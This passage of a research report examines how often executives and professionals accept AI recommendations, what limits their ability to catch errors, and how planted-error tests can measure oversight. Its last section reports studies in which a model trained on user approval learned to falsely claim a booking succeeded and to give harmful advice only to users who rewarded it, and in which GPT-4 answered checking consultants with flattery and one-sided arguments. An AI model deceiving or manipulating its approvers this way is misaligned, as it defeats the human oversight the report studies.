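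Malenko and Shen (2016), in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, found a larger effect in votes on executive pay in 2010 and 2011, where a negative recommendation from ISS reduced support by about 25 percentage points. They compared similar companies on either side of a cutoff that ISS used to decide which companies' pay to examine more closely. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because they concern different kinds of votes and the larger one applies to companies near the cutoff. Investors may rely more on an adviser for complicated pay packages than for ordinary director elections.

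A matching vote can also mean that the adviser followed the investor. Many large investors write their own voting rules and pay an adviser to apply them. The recommendation then reflects a judgment the investor made earlier, so near-total agreement is expected.

Glass Lewis announced in October 2025 that it would stop offering a single standard set of shareholder voting recommendations in 2027. In January 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan's asset-management business would stop using outside advisers for American votes and would use its in-house AI platform, Proxy IQ, to help with them.

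Influence is still hard to measure after the work moves in-house. JPMorgan could measure its platform's influence by asking staff to decide a random sample of contested votes before they see the platform's output.

### Direct evidence on executives using AI

No public study appears to have logged how often executives accept or reject AI recommendations in their own work. Surveys cover whether executives use or trust AI, but executives may not remember how often they followed its advice or know whether they would have made the same decision without it. The remaining evidence comes from experiments, in which researchers give executives a decision to make.

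Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders described a study in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2025. More than 300 managers and executives looked at the recent share price of the chip company Nvidia, and each privately forecast its price a month later. Some then discussed the forecast with colleagues, while others consulted ChatGPT, and everyone could revise their answer. ChatGPT users became more optimistic on average, and those who talked to colleagues became more cautious. The ChatGPT users became more overconfident and made worse forecasts than the other group.

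The first forecast shows what each person thought before getting advice, which most of the business records don't show. We can therefore be fairly confident that consulting ChatGPT affected the executives differently from talking to colleagues. We can be much less sure that ChatGPT made their judgment worse. Everyone was forecasting Nvidia's share price, so the accuracy result depends on how one volatile stock happened to move. If it had risen sharply instead, the more optimistic group's forecasts might have been more accurate.

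The task also differs from most executive decisions. A stock's price a month ahead is very hard to predict, and the participants had little of the private knowledge that helped the car-parts merchants with growing products. They weren't approving or rejecting a specific proposal from ChatGPT, so the experiment measures how their forecasts changed but doesn't give an acceptance or detection rate.

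## What do these records predict about executives facing AI recommendations?

Executives will probably approve nearly all the routine requests that an AI system sends them, and change or reject a much larger share of the plans it drafts. There are no public logs of executives' decisions, so this forecast depends on how closely their situation resembles those of the judges, clinicians, officials and programmers in the existing records. The resemblance is fairly good for a stream of small approvals but poor for a strategy document, partly because an AI system can tailor its draft to the person who has to approve it.

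### How executive approval compares

Six features seem to account for much of the difference between settings. The executive columns in this table are assumptions about a typical large company.

| | Drug alerts | Polish job profiles | Coding-agent prompts | Executive: routine approvals | Executive: strategy draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the person request it? | No | No, the procedure required it | Indirectly, by giving the agent a task | Indirectly, by setting up the system | Yes |
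| How many arrive? | Often several a day | One per client | Dozens or more a day | Dozens a week | A few a year |
| How often is it wrong? | Often irrelevant | Unknown | Seldom dangerous | Probably seldom | Hard to define |
| Do outcomes return quickly? | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | After months or years |
| Who must justify a departure? | Often the doctor | The caseworker | Nobody | Depends on the company | Usually nobody |
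| Can the person judge independently? | Yes, and has already chosen a drug | Partly, from an interview | Yes, by reading the command | Only by opening the file | Partly, from experience |
| Acceptance rate | About 20% | Over 96% | 97% | No data | No data |

What most clearly separates the doctors from the Polish caseworkers is that the doctors had already made a decision when the recommendation arrived.

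The ability to judge independently also depends on the kind of mistake. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, ties error detection to how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is, and how well the available interventions work. An executive can spot a duplicate payment by comparing two invoices, but a plan to enter a new market may rest on a mistaken assumption about a competitor that nobody can check for a year.

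### Why the 80% override rate doesn't carry over

Baseline agreement with drug alerts is close to zero because the alerts warn against prescriptions that clinicians have already chosen. An executive who asks an AI system which of three suppliers to choose may not have decided yet, and even a random choice made without the system would match its recommendation a third of the time.

Even within one profession, acceptance rates can differ widely between tools. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports that programmers accepted about 30% of the code that JetBrains' software suggested, unasked, while they typed. Users of Claude Code, an agent that they set to work on a task, approve 97% of its permission prompts. The 30% rate would have been a poor forecast of responses to the agent's prompts. The gap doesn't measure trust, however, because a programmer can ignore a suggestion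 by continuing to type, whereas rejecting a prompt holds up the task.

Professionals do accept some unsolicited advice, however. In *Effect of Automated Telephone Infectious Disease Consultations to Nonacademic Hospitals*, specialists automatically phoned treating doctors with advice about patients who had a dangerous bloodstream infection. The doctors followed 90% of recommendations to search for other sites of infection and 67% of those for surgery to control the source. This advice came from an expert discussing a particular patient, and much of it added to the doctor's plan rather than reversing it.

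Even so, professionals can be quite resistant to expert advice. *Adherence to recommendations by infectious disease consultants* found that clinicians fully followed the consultants' recommendations for 34.9% of patients and at least partly followed them for 59.5%. People don't always follow advice they ask for, either. Kenyan clinicians who had chosen to consult a language model often left their notes unchanged, though in some of those cases the model may have had nothing to correct.

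An executive's confidence probably matters too. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own answer and 35.9% when they were most confident. People presumably ask for advice more often when they are unsure, which would raise the acceptance rate for recommendations they request. A confident executive may reject more recommendations, whether or not that confidence is justified.

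The drug-alert records are a better guide to how executives would respond to software that interrupts them with warnings about decisions they have already made. If most of those warnings are irrelevant, an override rate of 80% would be unsurprising.

### What executives will probably do

An executive who receives dozens of routine requests a week, most of them sound, will probably accept more than 90% of them. The evidence for this is fairly strong, because Polish caseworkers, Spanish police officers and Claude Code users all accept at similar rates despite having little else in common. Board minutes also show similar rates, but for a different reason, which is that directors can have a proposal changed before they vote. The forecast could fail if many requests are visibly wrong or the executive already has a firm view on each one.

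Executives will probably push back more on plans that they read as a whole. Users rejected a far larger share of Claude Code's plans than of its permission prompts, and a security operations center, which investigates signs of hacking, provides similar evidence. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) examined 108 of the center's tickets for which an AI "companion" had drafted a report ending in a recommendation. Analysts reused some or all of the text in 91% of tickets, but agreed with the verdict in 67% and kept the recommendation in 69%.

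The analysts removed the recommendation from 24 of the 40 drafts in which the companion was uncertain and from 10 of the 30 in which it labeled the activity malicious. They kept it in the other 38 drafts. Often they knew how common an alert was at their organization, which the companion could not look up. An executive may similarly know that a certain customer threatens to leave before every renewal. A company that counted reused text as acceptance would miss most of this disagreement.

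This second prediction has moderate support. Both records come from technical work, and the security record is small. An executive with less relevant knowledge than those analysts might change much less.

The evidence is less clear on whether executives will reject fewer recommendations as they gain experience. Radiologists rejected fewer positive AI findings after the first year, and Claude Code testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session. But judges in Virginia and Kentucky moved back toward their old habits. These results may differ because people drift toward whatever takes the least effort, which is often a familiar sentence or bail amount for a judge and approval for someone clearing a queue of requests. There is therefore moderate support for predicting fewer rejections in routine approvals, and weak support in decisions that executives have made their own way for years.

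Feedback could reverse the trend. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed science, logic and probability questions with a language model that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable model persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants had not learned which model was reliable.

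Reliance in these experiments also tended to start high, and it fell only when participants saw evidence of errors. The participants in the first experiment were students, and each had only five conversations, so an executive might learn more over a year. But an executive who won't know for three years whether an acquisition worked is closer to the group without feedback. In a study of decisions such as lending and recruitment, EU Policy Lab (2025) found that human overseers followed AI advice equally often whether or not the developers had programmed the system for fairness.

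The best-supported prediction is that executives will differ widely in how often they accept AI recommendations. Pretrial judges differed from one another even when they used the same tool, and so did radiologists, hiring managers and Zara's country managers. An average from 500 executives would therefore be a poor forecast for a particular chief executive.

### How many errors can an executive catch?

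A high acceptance rate limits how many errors the executive can have caught. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong and *a* the share that the executive accepts. Out of *N* recommendations, the executive rejects (1 − *a*)*N*, and *eN* are wrong. Even if every rejection hits a wrong recommendation, the detection rate can't exceed:

(1 − *a*) / *e*

If the result is above 1, the limit is simply 100%. With 200 recommendations and an acceptance rate of 97%, the executive makes six rejections:

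| Share wrong | Wrong recommendations | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 100% |
| 5% | 10 | 60% |
| 10% | 20 | 30% |
| 20% | 40 | 15% |

At a 5% error rate, the six rejections can catch at most six of the ten errors, and may catch none. If the executive chose the six recommendations at random, there would be about a 73% chance that all six were sound.

The formula can also help a company set a minimum rejection rate. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, an executive has to reject at least 4% of all recommendations (0.8 × 0.05) to catch 80% of the errors, so one who accepts 97% can't have caught that many. If only 2% are wrong, an executive with the same acceptance rate could have caught every error.

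To use the limit, the company must estimate the error rate by reviewing a sample of both approved and rejected recommendations. It should also count a revision that fixes an error as a rejection. Otherwise, an executive who sends drafts back and approves the corrected versions will appear to have caught nothing. The formula also weights all errors equally, although approving one ruinous contract could cost more than approving nine duplicate invoices.

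### Testing executive review

Planting errors is the most direct way to measure how often an executive catches them. Someone else inserts, say, 20 flawed recommendations into several months of real ones, and a second check stops any that the executive approves from taking effect. The share the executive catches is the detection rate for errors of that kind.

Airports already do this with software that projects images of guns or explosives onto X-rays of passengers' bags. Many countries require it, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Airports also use the results to identify screeners who miss too many threats. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for the EU's own institutions, suggests regularly planting anomalies where they can't harm anyone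 or impair operators' work. It also suggests reporting detection rates to management, periodically testing people's decisions without the tool, and training top management in oversight.

How often people catch errors depends heavily on the errors and the setting. Participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) saw permission prompts for actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. They approved 40% to 67% of these prompts, depending on how the experiment divided control between the person and the software. That implies detection rates of 33% to 60%, well above the 13.6% among Anthropic's testers. Neither result is a sound estimate for a particular company's executives.

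Planted errors can also make people more alert than usual. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T among Ls when only 10% of the displays contained one. Adding displays with a T helped the students find more of the Ts in the original displays, apparently because Ts seemed more common. The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. A test with fake invoices might therefore overstate how well an executive normally catches fake invoices and show little about how well they catch a bad sales forecast.

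Twenty planted errors are also too few for a precise result. If an executive caught ten, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would run from about 27% to 73%. Pooling results from several executives would narrow the interval but hide the differences between them.

For larger decisions, executives could record their own choice before they see the recommendation. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyzes decisions this way, looking at cases where the person first disagreed with the AI and calculating acceptance separately for right and wrong advice. Here is an invented example with 100 decisions:

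| Executive's response | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed from the start | 57 | 3 |
| Disagreed, then switched to the AI's choice | 24 | 7 |
| Disagreed and kept the original choice | 6 | 3 |

Baseline agreement is 60% and the acceptance rate is 91%, so the AI's influence is 31 percentage points. An ordinary approval log would contain only the acceptance rate. The executive rejected three of the 13 wrong recommendations, a detection rate of 23%. When the executive initially disagreed with the AI, they switched 80% of the time if it was right and 70% if it was wrong, which suggests that they could barely tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

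Writing down a choice may make people more reluctant to change it. A company could account for this by requiring written choices in a random sample of decisions and checking whether executives accept the AI's recommendations more or less often in that sample than in the rest. It would also need a way to judge whether the executive or the AI was right. Results eventually show this for forecasts and prices, but they may not for a strategy. In that case, the best available standard might be the judgment of a panel that doesn't know which option the AI recommended.

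Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a similar difficulty for regulators. Checklists are cheap but can't show that oversight works, while tests of whether people catch errors take expertise and money and may not apply in other settings. A sensible compromise would be to reserve these tests for approvals that could do serious damage.

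The same methods could show whether requiring reasons helps. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students who had to justify their decisions in writing accepted 41% of flawed AI writing suggestions, while those who only selected suggestions accepted 65%. The requirement didn't significantly change their acceptance of sound suggestions. These results are more encouraging than those of the warfarin alert trial, perhaps because the students had to compose an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a reason for agreement as well as disagreement, which would avoid the one-sided burden on officials, although a busy executive might ask the AI to write the reason.

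### Authority, staff and independent judges

Executives are likely to resist AI recommendations more than caseworkers or paid testers do, because a chief executive doesn't risk a reprimand for rejecting one and can tell the finance department to rework the numbers. Colleagues may also help. In a Nvidia forecasting experiment by Parra-Moyano and colleagues, executives who discussed their forecasts with peers improved them.

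Having the authority to reject a recommendation doesn't give executives the time to evaluate it. The European hotel managers were free to reject any price, but mostly left the recommendations unanswered. Staff provide an independent check only if they look at evidence that the AI didn't supply. If the finance department has the same AI review its own proposal, the executive may not be getting a second opinion.

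Executives could also have separate software check the recommendations. In Anthropic's test, the company's automated check blocked 89% of the planted commands, most of which the human testers had approved. The testers caught only six commands that the check missed, so combining the two would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic was promoting the check, and the test covered obviously dangerous commands, not business judgment. For errors that obvious, a good automated check might still protect an executive much more than another approval button.

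Goh and colleagues found that New York judges' citywide acceptance rates barely changed between 2021 and 2023, which is the strongest evidence that professionals don't generally accept more recommendations over time. The judges could read the file and hear the lawyers, and they had their own views about whom to release. Executives who have hired senior managers or bought companies for decades may be just as hard to sway. This is a good reason to lower the predicted acceptance rate for those decisions, but a much weaker reason to lower it for hundreds of small approvals on which the executive has no settled view.

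Most of the mid-Atlantic judges who overrode a bail algorithm would have done better to follow it, so executives who keep rejecting an AI system's recommendations aren't necessarily showing good judgment. They could be protecting the company from the system's errors or repeating their own mistakes.

### When the AI adapts to its approver

The main reason to doubt these predictions is that most of the tools in these records didn't tailor their wording or options to win approval. The PSA gave every Dane County judge the same kind of printout. An AI system that drafts a strategy can select which options and risks to include and how to describe them. If it presents the plan it recommends beside two weak alternatives, the executive may reject the alternatives and feel that the review was thorough.

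Jones and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence that this matters. The language models they tested were substantially more persuasive in conversation than when participants saw only a one-line statement of the model's answer. Most of the field records concern something closer to the one-line statement. In another of their experiments, language models persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. The researchers had told the models which answer to argue for, so the results show what a model can do when told to persuade.

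A model could also learn to seek approval without such an instruction. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on approval from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to report a successful booking or to talk the user out of the trip. In a simulated therapy task where only 2% of users would reward harmful advice, the model learned to give harmful advice to those users and behave properly with everyone else.

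An executive's approval could serve as a similar training signal. If it did, a company could test the system on 50 managers and find nothing wrong, while the system gave misleading advice to the one executive who rewarded it. But the experiment used simulated users and a 2024 model, and it doesn't show that any company's system has learned to mislead its executives.

Some evidence also comes from a study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that 72 of the study's 244 consultants tried to check the model's answers. The model responded to their questions with more statistics supporting its conclusion, then with apologies and flattery, and then with a wider mix of arguments, according to Walsh in *How generative AI ‘persuasion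 bombs’ users*. These consultants checked the answers as a careful executive would, but the conversation gave them more advocacy than independent evidence.

Downes objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. Both objections are fair, since newer models may respond differently and a model that defends a reasonable choice isn't necessarily manipulating anyone. Checking a recommendation against sources outside the conversation will probably remain good advice.

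A flattering AI may also weaken people's initial leanings rather than confirm them. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 participants which way they were leaning on a range of economic and social decisions before some of them talked to a chatbot. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet on average the conversations brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and improved accuracy on tasks with a correct answer.

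A more sycophantic version weakened this effect, but still didn't push people further apart than having no conversation did. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable. The chatbot's information apparently outweighed its flattery. That may not hold when an AI is defending its own proposal, since these participants were making their own choices rather than approving a plan the chatbot had written.

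Human advisers tailor their proposals too, and directors see only one option in almost every board decision. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between language models and people, though results varied greatly between studies. So an executive who switches from human advisers to an AI system won't necessarily become easier to persuade. But one system can write for thousands of executives, and its developers could train it on all of those executives' approvals, far more than any human adviser could learn from.

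If AI systems adapt in this way, the forecast should change most for strategy drafts. Executives already accept so many routine requests that the rate has little room to rise, but those who now reject a third of plans might come to reject very few, even if the plans were no better. A company could test for this by randomly giving executives either the AI's draft or a plain version written by someone else, with the same recommendation and evidence. If executives approved more plans when reading the AI's drafts, whether the plans were sound or flawed, the wording would be persuading them without improving their judgment.
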